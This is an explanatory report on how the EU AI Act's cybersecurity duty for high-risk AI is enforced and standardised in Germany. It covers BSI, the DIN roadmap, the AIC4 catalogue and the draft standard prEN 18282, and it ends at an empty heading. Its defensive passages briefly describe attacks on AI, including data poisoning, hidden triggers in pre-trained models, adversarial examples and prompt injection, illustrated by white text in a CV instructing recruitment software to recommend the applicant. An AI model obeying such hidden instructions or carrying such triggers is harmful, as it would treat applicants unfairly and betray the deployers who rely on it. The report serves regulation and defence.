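# Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the EU AI Act: enforcement and standards

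## What the AI Act requires on cybersecurity and who checks it

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is mostly a product safety law for AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. High-risk systems must be secure against attack. The Act states this requirement in a few general sentences, leaving the technical detail to European standards and most of the checking to companies and national authorities. An amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better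 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

In Germany the lead authority for the Act is the Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Network Agency. Security expertise comes from the Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik (BSI), or Federal Office for Information Security, the federal cybersecurity agency. BSI is based in Bonn and answers to the Federal Ministry of the Interior. Since 2021 it has also had a site on the university campus in Saarbrücken. *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025), a set of BSI slides for a conference in Linz, put the staff there at about 30, with two AI units. One unit works on the security of AI, the other on assessment methods and technical support for consumer protection. BSI's AI staff study new attacks on AI systems, develop countermeasures,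 write test criteria and build test tools. New criteria are needed because, according to BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* page, standards for conventional IT do not carry over directly to modern AI systems, so auditors have little basis for certifying them. BSI set up a Centre of Excellence for AI in 2019 to coordinate work on the problem.

### The duty in Article 15

Article 15 sets out the cybersecurity duty in paragraphs 1 and 5. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems that reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. (The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market; the deployer is the organisation that uses it.) Paragraph 5 requires these systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised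 third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The protective measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, and "where appropriate" they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for a list of attacks specific to AI.

The law firm Lewis Silkin sees some proportionality in this wording, which is a fair reading. The wording also makes the duty hard to test, because the two paragraphs use the word "appropriate" three times and Article 15 gives no scale for judging it.

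The Act lists five attacks. It briefly describes data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, but does not describe confidentiality attacks or model flaws.

- Data poisoning is manipulation of the training data. Someone slips photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker into a training set and labels them as speed limits, and the finished system misreads every stop sign that carries the sticker.
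- Model poisoning is manipulation of a pre-trained component that the provider builds on. A provider downloads a ready-made language model for its recruitment software, and the model contains a hidden trigger that pushes any CV with a certain phrase to the top.
- Adversarial examples, also known as model evasion, are inputs that an attacker designs to make a finished model err. A man puts on glasses with a specially computed pattern and a face recognition system takes him for somebody else.
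- Confidentiality attacks extract information that should stay secret. By querying a diagnostic system many times, an attacker works out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.
- Model flaws are, on the most natural reading, weaknesses in the model itself that an attacker can use. A credit-scoring model has learnt to treat an empty field as a good sign, and applicants who find this out leave the field empty.

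Article 15 treats robustness separately from cybersecurity, in paragraph 4, as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. In practice the two overlap. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte et al. point out that a model that behaves as expected on data like its original test data can still go wrong on slightly altered inputs, whether or not the alteration is deliberate. Traffic signs, which BSI has worked on, are an example. Misreading a sign because it is covered in mud falls under paragraph 4, but the same misreading falls under paragraph 5 if somebody stuck a pattern on the sign to fool the camera. Nolte et al. conclude that both requirements demand resilience against disruptions of performance, and they find shortcomings in the provisions that standards and benchmarks would have to fix.

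The duty also extends beyond the listed attacks. An AI system runs on ordinary servers and networks, and according to a recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should take this underlying infrastructure into account as well.

Under point (3)(b)(ii) on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must also state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which they have tested and validated the system and which the deployer can expect. They must name any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. This matters because a provider cannot report a tested level without having run a test, and a deployer or an authority can later check the system against that level. However, the clause requires metrics only for accuracy. A provider can write that a system classifies 97% of images correctly, and readers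 will know roughly what that means, but security has no comparable unit.

### How a general duty becomes testable

EU product law relies mainly on harmonised standards, and the AI Act adopts this approach. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies write a technical standard. Once the Commission publishes a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". Under paragraph 1 of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, this means the law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says this shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts the system has to show that it fails to meet the requirements.

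The words "to the extent" limit the presumption to what a standard covers. If a cybersecurity standard covered data poisoning but not model flaws, following it would create no presumption for model flaws. Each standard the Commission accepts will therefore come with an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act.

The Commission has asked for AI standards in ten areas, including cybersecurity. JTC 21, a joint committee that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is responsible for writing them. Its draft on cybersecurity is prEN 18282. Experts join through their national standards body, which in Germany is DIN or DKE. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft. A finished standard carries the presumption of conformity only if the Commission reviews its substance and then publishes its reference. According to the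 FAQ, CEN and CENELEC would publish the first of these standards in 2026, and the Commission would then review them.

Providers do not have to use a harmonised standard, but a provider that uses another method has to demonstrate from scratch that the result satisfies Article 15.

If the standards do not arrive, the Commission can write its own rules, known as common specifications. The European Commission's *Article 41* page lists two conditions. First, the Commission must have requested a standard, and either no standards body accepted the request, the deadline passed, or the result falls short of the request or gives too little weight to fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard on the requirement, and none can be expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but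 they are somewhat more binding, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal them once it publishes the reference to a harmonised standard on the same requirement.

The Commission must also issue guidelines under Article 96 that cover how to apply Articles 8 to 15, including the cybersecurity requirements. According to the EU portal Interoperable Europe, the Commission planned to develop guidance on the high-risk requirements during 2026. Guidelines can explain how the Commission understands a word like "appropriate", but following them does not create a presumption of conformity, so a provider must still show that its system complies.

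A high-risk system can also satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. Under a paragraph that the Digital Omnibus added to Article 42, a system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its conditions counts as compliant with those requirements.

### Who checks

Most Annex III systems go on sale without an outside assessment. For points 2 to 8 of that annex, which cover everything on the list except biometrics, the European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes "internal control". This means the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, checking that its own system meets the legal requirements. A company that sells software for sorting job applications therefore decides for itself whether its defences against poisoned training data are appropriate.

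*Recital 125* justifies limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" on the grounds that professional certifiers have experience in product safety, while these AI systems pose risks of a different nature. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other Annex III systems, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

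Biometric systems come under stricter rules. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between internal control and an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation with official authorisation for the task. It loses that choice in the following cases:

- no harmonised standard exists and no common specifications are available;
- the provider has not applied the standard, or has applied only part of it;
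- common specifications exist and the provider has not applied them;
- the Commission has published the standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body is compulsory for the restricted part.

Until the necessary standards or common specifications are available, every provider of a high-risk biometric system must have it checked by a notified body once the duties apply. Late standards therefore mean more work for these bodies and for the authority that has to approve them.

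A notified body's work is closer to an audit than to an attempt to hack the system. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the AI system's technical documentation and the provider's quality management system, which it then keeps under surveillance.

For products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, the assessment follows the product's own law and also covers the AI Act's requirements. Some of those laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Here too, a missing cybersecurity standard can therefore make an outside assessment necessary.

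A notified body needs permission from a notifying authority, a public authority that examines the applicant, designates it and reports it to the Commission and the other member states. Each designation covers particular types of system. The Omnibus introduced a list of codes for these types, with separate codes for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Under KI-MIG, the German implementing law of July 2026, BSI is the notifying authority for biometric AI, so it decides who may assess a face recognition system but does not assess the system itself.

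A market surveillance authority deals with systems that are already on the market. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Market surveillance* page, the authority checks samples of AI products and documents such as declarations of conformity, follows up complaints and imposes measures where it finds a breach. For a recruitment tool that only its own provider has assessed, market surveillance is the first official check, and it may come long after the first customers have started using the product. The authority itself acts as the notified body only where police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment.

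National market surveillance authorities do not supervise all AI systems. The Omnibus made the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions for systems built on a company's own model include AI in Annex I products and in critical infrastructure. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

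### When the duties apply

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The Commission proposed to change these dates on 19 November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the legislators split the AI part from a larger package and hurried it through so it would take effect before the first deadline. The resulting AI Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline.

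Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 15, will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, whether or not the standards are ready. In the Omnibus, the legislators said they postponed these sections because standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and because member states were late in setting up their authorities. Germany was one of those member states, since KI-MIG took effect only on 29 July 2026.

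The start date for the rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies did not change. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the copy of Article 113 in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. This order makes sense because assessors must be approved before they can approve any systems.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years, even if attackers learn more about it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

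## The German standardization roadmap and BSI's early test criteria, 2019 to 2023

Germany began planning its AI standards before the European Commission had proposed the AI Act. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs commissioned DIN and DKE to write a standardization roadmap for AI, a report that surveys existing standards, identifies gaps and recommends how to fill them. The roadmap has no legal force, but it contains an early German list of what a cybersecurity standard for AI should cover, and BSI staff helped write it while BSI was developing its own test criteria.

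### The two editions

The project started in October 2019 with an event at the ministry that drew more than 300 people. According to DIN's slides *Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), 180 authors wrote 236 pages in seven months and held more than 60 meetings. In the foreword to DIN's *German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Wolfgang Wahlster, who headed the steering group, and DIN's chairman Christoph Winterhalter called Germany the first country to present a comprehensive analysis of this kind.

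Work on the second edition of DIN's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) began in January 2022. The Commission had proposed the AI Act since the first edition, so the new edition also had to identify the standards that the Act would need. It added sociotechnical systems, financial services and energy as topics.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Presented | 30 November 2020 | 9 December 2022 |
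| Experts | about 300 | more than 570 |
| Working groups | 7 | 9 |
| Needs | 78 | 116 |
| Overarching recommendations | 5 | 6 |

DIN's later brochures give totals of 83 and 122 needs. The difference comes from counting: the brochures add the overarching recommendations to the needs.

### What was missing in IT security

The roadmap's first edition treated IT security as a separate topic and set out 14 needs. The second edition combined IT security with safety in one chapter, which repeated the 14 needs and described what had become of them.

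The second edition discusses data poisoning more than any other attack. It also covers adversarial examples and attempts to extract training data from a finished model. The working group warned that removing names from data is often not enough to protect privacy. Someone who knows the hospital and the period of treatment may still be able to identify a patient with a rare disease from an MRI scan of the head.

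The ISO/IEC 27000 series, which sets out how organisations should manage information security, was the obvious starting point. Its basic goals, such as confidentiality, integrity and availability, apply to AI as much as to any other software, so the working group did not reject these standards. It did want experts to check whether they needed additions for AI.

Data poisoning can change an AI system without any change to its program code, so protection must start when the data are created and continue while the system is in use. Weaknesses in AI are also hard to find. A tester who knows nothing about a model's internals can only enter inputs and look at the outputs, which makes vulnerabilities much harder to find and fix. According to DIN, there was already a lot of preparatory work on IT and software security, but connecting it to AI remained "a very significant challenge".

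Two years after the roadmap's first edition, standards bodies were working on three of its 14 security needs and partly on another five. The three were risk management, a way to classify AI by how critical it is, and the origin and protection of data. No standards body had taken up the other six, which included security metrics for learning systems. The working group saw research as the next step for those metrics.

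Progress was also slow on "controls", the specific measures that an organisation takes against a threat and that an auditor can check. No German standards body had taken up the work, and ISO/IEC 27090, an international project on threats to AI systems, was still an early working draft. The working group wanted more effort on controls because certification depends on lists of suitable ones.

### BSI's own criteria

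In 2021, before such a standard existed, BSI published the AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4) for cloud services that use machine learning, such as an online service that reads scanned invoices. AIC4 builds on C5, BSI's older catalogue for general cloud security, and adds criteria in seven areas: security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability, and bias.

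An auditor under AIC4 mainly checks the provider's controls. For security and robustness, the provider must work out how someone could attack the service, test the model against such attacks, take countermeasures where necessary and deal with the remaining risk. The auditor looks for evidence of each step and, in the more demanding type of audit, also checks whether the controls worked over a longer period. The invoice service, for instance, would have to show that it had tested its model with manipulated scans and acted on the results.

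AIC4 sets no general minimum score for robustness. The customer uses the auditor's report to decide whether the service is secure enough for the intended use. This made the catalogue usable at once for very different services, but it left open how much security is enough, a question that Article 15 of the AI Act later raised with the word "appropriate".

BSI also examined what auditors could already check, together with the TÜV association, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, a research institute in Berlin. Their first joint paper, *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2021), concluded that the methods, tools and standards for auditing AI were still under development or not ready for practical use. A central difficulty is that desirable properties conflict. For example, a large model that copes with many situations may perform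 better than a small one, but it is harder to verify.

The paper recommended starting with a few uses where security and safety matter most. Experts would find out which tests work there, collect them in a toolbox and try them on other uses. Technical guidelines would come next, then standards. A second paper, subtitled *From Principles to Practice*, followed in 2022. It proposed a "certification readiness matrix", a table showing how far AI systems can already be audited in each phase of their life cycle and for each property, such as security or explainability.

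This order of work is sensible if the tests are immature, but it is slow, and the AI Act left little time. In its draft request, the Commission had already asked for European standards on the cybersecurity of AI systems in general. The roadmap's working group on security also preferred a general standard, with supplements for particular sectors, because companies want to work with as few standards as possible. Rules on access control, for example, could be the same in every sector, with additional rules for medical devices.

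### The security needs of 2022 in detail

The second edition contains seven new security needs, numbered 02-05 to 02-11. The working group addressed five of them to standards bodies and two to researchers.

Needs 02-05 and 02-06 together contain the chapter's main idea, which is to describe attacks on AI in the terms of ordinary IT security. The first step is to divide the AI component into data and processes. A diagram by Henrich Pöhls of the University of Passau separates, among other things, the raw input, the training data, the training process, the evaluation and the finished model. The second step is to describe each attack as a violation of a known security goal for one of these parts. Data poisoning, for example, violates the integrity of the training data.

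Once an attack is described in this way, existing controls may help against it. A company that records where its data come from makes it harder for an attacker to slip in manipulated data, even if it introduced the records for other reasons. Auditors could then reuse parts of existing IT certification. AI needs a new control where no existing one fits.

In the roadmap, DIN names BSI's AIC4 catalogue and a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA as a basis for matching attacks with security goals. (The reference number in the text mistakenly leads to a BSI paper on quantum machine learning; AIC4 is the next entry in the bibliography.) The working group wanted both documents to feed into the international committees on IT security and on AI, without contradictions between the two. The roadmap therefore recommended AIC4 as a starting point for a standard but did not adopt its criteria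 unchanged.

The working group acknowledged that some attacks do not fit the existing goals and require their own criteria. Adversarial examples are probably among these attacks. Someone who holds a specially patterned picture in front of a camera has not broken into the system or altered stored data, so access controls and data records are of little use.

Need 02-11 addresses this problem by asking researchers for better ways to measure robustness against both natural disturbances and deliberate attacks. Methods for measuring resistance to attacks already existed in 2022, but they did not work for all models and uses, and there were no reference values. If a model classifies 95% of images correctly under normal conditions and 60% under a certain attack, an auditor can report both figures but cannot tell from them whether 60% is good or bad for that kind of model. The working group wanted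 methods that work regardless of how a model is built, including for large models, and that allow comparison between models.

Need 02-09 addressed the AI Act itself, calling for metrics and controls to measure and prevent attacks, methods for testing and certification, and requirements for auditors. The working group also recommended that the cybersecurity and AI committees form a joint group. It expected the necessary standards to be available when the Act was adopted, from 2024 onwards. That was too optimistic, particularly since the metrics depended on research that the same chapter described as unfinished. According to Need 02-10, there were no tools for testing the cybersecurity of AI and no criteria for judging such tools.

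### BSI's part in the roadmap

BSI's clearest role was in testing and certification. According to the lists in DIN's second edition, Daniel Loevenich of BSI headed the working group on this topic with Maximilian Poretschkin of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS. Loevenich also belonged to a 24-member expert group that supported the coordination group, which led the project and was responsible for the roadmap's content and direction. The coordination group had replaced the first edition's steering group in May 2021, and none of its 17 members came from BSI.

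The roadmap lists seven people from BSI as authors, including Loevenich, Fabian Petsch and Arndt von Twickel, and an eighth, Frederic Raber, as a further member of the working groups. Petsch and von Twickel also co-wrote the 2021 paper on auditable AI, and von Twickel co-wrote the one from 2022. Both papers are in the roadmap's bibliography.

Two other people, Rasmus Adler of the Fraunhofer institute IESE and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug of the company neurocat, headed the working group on security and safety. The list of authors is alphabetical and does not assign anyone to a chapter, so it does not show who wrote the security needs or whether BSI staff contributed to them. The references to AIC4 prove only that the working group knew and valued BSI's catalogue.

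One diagram in the chapter on testing gives BSI as its source. It sorts the requirements for AI into three levels: ethical and legal principles, requirements for a particular use, and technical properties. For a system that examines X-rays, a technical test measures how often it assigns an image to the correct disease. The requirements for that particular use determine whether this accuracy is good enough to support a radiologist. Many sectors could therefore use the same technical tests, with each sector deciding what results it needs. The chapter ends by recommending a certification programme that works across all uses of AI, which became the first of the roadmap's six overarching recommendations.

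### What followed

DIN and DKE began implementing the second edition of the roadmap with an online event on 26 January 2023, according to DIN's *Standardization Roadmap AI* page. Since then DIN has described the progress in short brochures.

The first edition had recommended a basic security standard for all AI. More than three years later, DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI*, dated 5 February 2024, lists only the responsible committee for this recommendation, the one for IT security techniques. For some of the other recommendations, the brochure gives the number of a standard or draft.

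DIN's brochure *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) reports that, as of 22 April 2024, DIN had set up three ad hoc groups to make the needs identified in the roadmap's second edition more specific. One dealt with IT security, another with AI-specific attack scenarios and protection against them, and the third with model validation and risk assessment. The first two correspond closely to the security chapter, but the brochure does not give their members or results, so it is unclear whether BSI took part.

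Progress on testing tools was more visible. DIN's list of new projects includes DIN SPEC 92006, which addresses the gap behind need 02-10 by setting requirements for tools that test AI. A DIN SPEC is quicker to produce than a full standard because it does not require all interested parties to agree. Another project, DIN SPEC 92005, deals with uncertainty in machine learning.

The roadmap also brought new people into standardization, one of its aims. By April 2024, DIN had recruited 247 AI experts. Of these, 63 joined standards committees, where they could work on formal standards, and 184 joined less permanent groups such as the ad hoc groups.

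DIN updated this brochure on 4 December 2024. There appears to be no later progress report and no third edition of the roadmap.

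## The European cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI, 2021 to 2026

The roadmap's working group on security expected standards for the AI Act from 2024 onwards. As of December 2026, the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, released it for comment in May 2026, and the standard's catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

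### How JTC 21 makes a standard

The work began when the Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards. The European Ombudsman dates this request to May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. In 2025 the Commission replaced it with one covering Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the final Act. The two bodies must report every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

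JTC 21 divides the drafting among working groups. Working group 2, led by an association of small businesses, handles risk and quality management. Working group 5, which has its secretariat at Danish Standards, handles cybersecurity. Seven European Commission officials have registered as observers in JTC 21, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the Ombudsman. Five come from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. Only one comes from the unit for cybersecurity policy, and the Commission describes that official as less active.

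National standards bodies follow this work through "mirror" groups, which discuss the European drafts, send experts to the working groups and prepare their country's comments and vote. DIN's mirror group for prEN 18282 is "Applications", part of its information technology committee. German experts, whether from companies, universities or BSI, normally join the project through this group.

When a draft is ready, it goes to a public enquiry. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the procedure for another JTC 21 draft. The participating countries have 12 weeks to vote and comment, and 17 partner and liaison organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), can comment too. Anyone else can comment through a national standards body. The working group then revises the text, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote on it.

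CEN's members must adopt a finished European standard without changing it. DIN will therefore have to publish the cybersecurity standard in Germany even if German experts consider parts of it too weak. Those experts have to raise their objections during the drafting or the enquiry.

### What the draft covers

The introduction, the scope, many of the definitions and the table of contents of prEN 18282 are public. The requirements, in clauses 5 to 12, are only in the full draft, which DIN sells from €149.80.

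The draft standard's scope closely follows Article 15(5) of the AI Act. It covers measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the five kinds of attack listed there. The draft is for high-risk systems in any sector, but providers of other AI systems can also use it.

The draft, prEN 18282, covers only security problems specific to AI. Conventional security, such as protecting the servers and networks a system runs on, is still required but falls outside the draft's scope. This keeps the standard from repeating existing rules on IT security. It also limits the standard's legal value, because the presumption of conformity applies only to what a standard covers. A hospital's diagnostic system could meet every requirement in the draft and still be insecure because its administrator password is easy to guess. The provider would need another way to show that the system's conventional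 security is adequate, for instance through the Cyber Resilience Act if the system falls under it.

Clauses 5 to 12 follow the order in which a provider would work. Clause 5 sets out a general framework. The provider then describes the system's circumstances and the assets that need protection (clause 6), looks for vulnerabilities (7) and threats (8), and works out which risks matter (9). It then chooses measures (10), tests them (11) and documents the process (12). The results feed into the risk management that the AI Act already requires, so the provider does not need a second system for security risks.

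Some of the definitions fill gaps in the Act. A model flaw is a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that somebody exploits. A note adds that such flaws exist independently of attacks, which does not quite fit the definition. Confidentiality attacks include copying a model by querying it repeatedly, finding out what was in its training data and extracting hidden instructions from a chatbot.

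The draft also defines prompt injection, which the Act does not list. The attacker either types instructions into the system (direct injection) or hides them in material the system will read later (indirect injection). For example, a job applicant could add white text to a CV telling the recruitment software to recommend them. Threats to generative AI have their own clause, 10.6, but it is only about a page long, compared with about two pages for data poisoning. That seems short for a standard that will apply from 2027, when many high-risk systems are likely to contain a language model.

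### Data poisoning, from the law to the test

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". An attacker could, for example, poison the training set of a traffic sign system with photographs of stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits. The draft standard divides the provider's duty into a series of tasks.

The provider first has to decide whether the attack is relevant. The risk may be low if it took all the photographs itself and few people can change the files, and is higher if it collected them from the internet. The draft's definition of data poisoning is wider than the Act's because it also covers manipulated data that a finished system uses while running or looks up in a collection of documents. A provider that buys a ready-made model and connects it to its own document store would therefore have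 to consider poisoning even if it never trains anything. However, the draft's scope still describes data poisoning only as manipulation of the training dataset, and JTC 21 should resolve that difference before publication.

Clause 10.1 then has a separate heading for each of the five types of measure in the Act. For the traffic signs, they could look like this (the examples are illustrations, not quotations from the draft):

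- Prevent: the provider records where each photograph came from and restricts who can change the labels.
- Detect: it searches the training set for groups of similar images with unexpected labels.
- Respond: it stops using the affected model when it finds the manipulated photographs.
- Resolve: it removes them and retrains the model.
- Control: it limits the damage from any it has missed, for instance by having the car compare the sign with a map.

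In prEN 18282, "control" means limiting or containing the consequences of an attack over time. The German roadmap used the word more broadly, for any security measure that an auditor can check.

Clause 11.4 is titled "Poisoning resistance testing". The public text does not show which tests the draft requires, but a tester could, for example, add images of stickered stop signs to a copy of the training data and see whether the provider's checks find them, or how many it takes to change the model's behaviour. Clause 12 covers records of the threat, the risk, the measures and the tests, as well as the instructions for use, where Article 13 requires the provider to state the level of security it has tested.

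### How objective are the criteria?

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Such criteria would be the most important part of the document, since neither Article 15 nor BSI's AIC4 catalogue for cloud services defines how much security is enough.

Clause 11.9, which covers acceptance criteria, is probably too short to set pass marks for face recognition, credit scoring and every other high-risk use. The table of contents puts it on the same page as several other headings. More likely, the clause explains how providers should set and justify their own criteria. An auditor could then check whether the provider chose a threshold before the test and had good reasons for it. But the auditor would still not know whether a model that gets 60% of images right under attack is good enough, which was the problem the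 roadmap described in 2022.

The introduction also lets a provider use another measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. This is sensible because defences are still developing and some do not work for every type of model. But two providers of similar systems could then take quite different measures and both follow the standard.

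The Commission will have to decide whether prEN 18282 is precise enough. Its reviewers' checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to have reproducible tests. Requirements should also apply to the product and its properties, not to the company that makes it. Much of the draft appears to describe a process for the company to follow, although the clauses on measures and testing deal more directly with the product.

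The meaning of "risk" could also cause problems. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management, as a basis for the Act's rules on quality management, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. A note on cybersecurity risk in prEN 18282 refers to harm to an organisation, a phrase based on the ISO/IEC 27000 series on information security, whereas the AI Act is mainly concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If someone poisons a recruitment system, hundreds of applicants could lose a fair chance of a job with little harm to the company. The draft's introduction already mentions harm to people, so JTC 21 could easily fix the note.

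### Why the standard is late

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the AI Act |
| 2 October 2024 | The European cybersecurity project begins |
| 30 April 2025 | Original deadline for the standards |
| 27 August 2025 | Planned date for submitting prEN 18282 to the enquiry |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt measures to speed up the work |
| 7 May 2026 | prEN 18282 goes to the enquiry |
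| 15 July 2026 | The German enquiry ends |
| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk duties begin for Annex III systems |

The cybersecurity project started almost a year and a half after the request, seven months before the original deadline. That left very little time for drafting, an enquiry and a formal vote, even without further problems.

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of JTC 21's draft standards for the Act. They criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission has not published separate findings for cybersecurity, so it is unclear how much of the delay to prEN 18282 came from this review.

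On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects that were unrelated to the Commission's request, as ETUC reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In mid-October they allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry was positive. They also asked it to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* does not name the six drafts.

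### The dispute over speed and openness

National bodies normally vote on a draft, see how the working group has handled their comments, and then hold a second, formal vote. Skipping the formal vote saves time but removes this check. CEN and CENELEC announced that JTC 21 would address comments from a positive enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. If German experts reported a serious gap in the poisoning tests but most countries approved the draft, the gap could remain in the published standard. If the Commission accepted that version, providers would benefit from the presumption of conformity until a better version replaced it.

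CEN and CENELEC defended the decision as exceptional and temporary, and pointed out that the enquiry remains open to everyone. The small group would also have to show its drafts to the full working groups for final comments. These are reasonable safeguards against a few people writing a standard alone, but they do less for a commenter who finds a mistake during the enquiry, because the correction may have to wait for the next edition.

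Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, three months before the shortcut. It said that the Commission had not made CEN and CENELEC publish the names of JTC 21's members or the interests they represent, and that big technology companies dominated the work. Both concerns carry more weight when a small group finishes the drafts.

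The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that AI standards need technical expertise from industry. It cited a JTC 21 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. That figure is hard to interpret because an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and the complainant had asked for consultants to disclose their clients. The Commission also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude companies that provide AI systems.

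The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, however, it called on the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Drafts may still be hard to obtain. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission reads this as applying only once the Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, which would exclude drafts and meeting minutes.

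### Where the standard stands in December 2026

DIN published the draft in English on 15 May 2026 and accepted comments until 15 July. Danish Standards and its Nordic partners held a webinar in June to explain the text and how to comment on it, according to SFS's *Public Enquiry Seminar* (2026). The result of the enquiry does not appear to be public. In early November, DIN's project page still listed only the May draft, so it is unclear whether prEN 18282 will need a formal vote.

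The standard has not been referenced in the Official Journal, so following the draft gives a provider no presumption of conformity. EN 18286, which covers quality management under Article 17, is the only AI Act standard known to have been referenced there. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published standard in support of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its Official Journal reference to 14 October 2026. EN 18286 also touches on cybersecurity, but its purpose is to support Article 17, so it cannot replace a standard for Article 15.

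The enquiry on EN 18286 ended on 22 January 2026, almost nine months before the standard's reference appeared. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would get its reference around April 2027, some eight months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. That would meet the legal deadline but leave little time for providers, who may have to retrain their models and change how they collect data. A negative vote or a critical review by the Commission could use up the remaining time.

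In its February reply, the Commission said it did not plan to write common specifications, which are rules it can issue itself if standards are not delivered. It preferred to consider guidance for the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### BSI's part and its interim guidance

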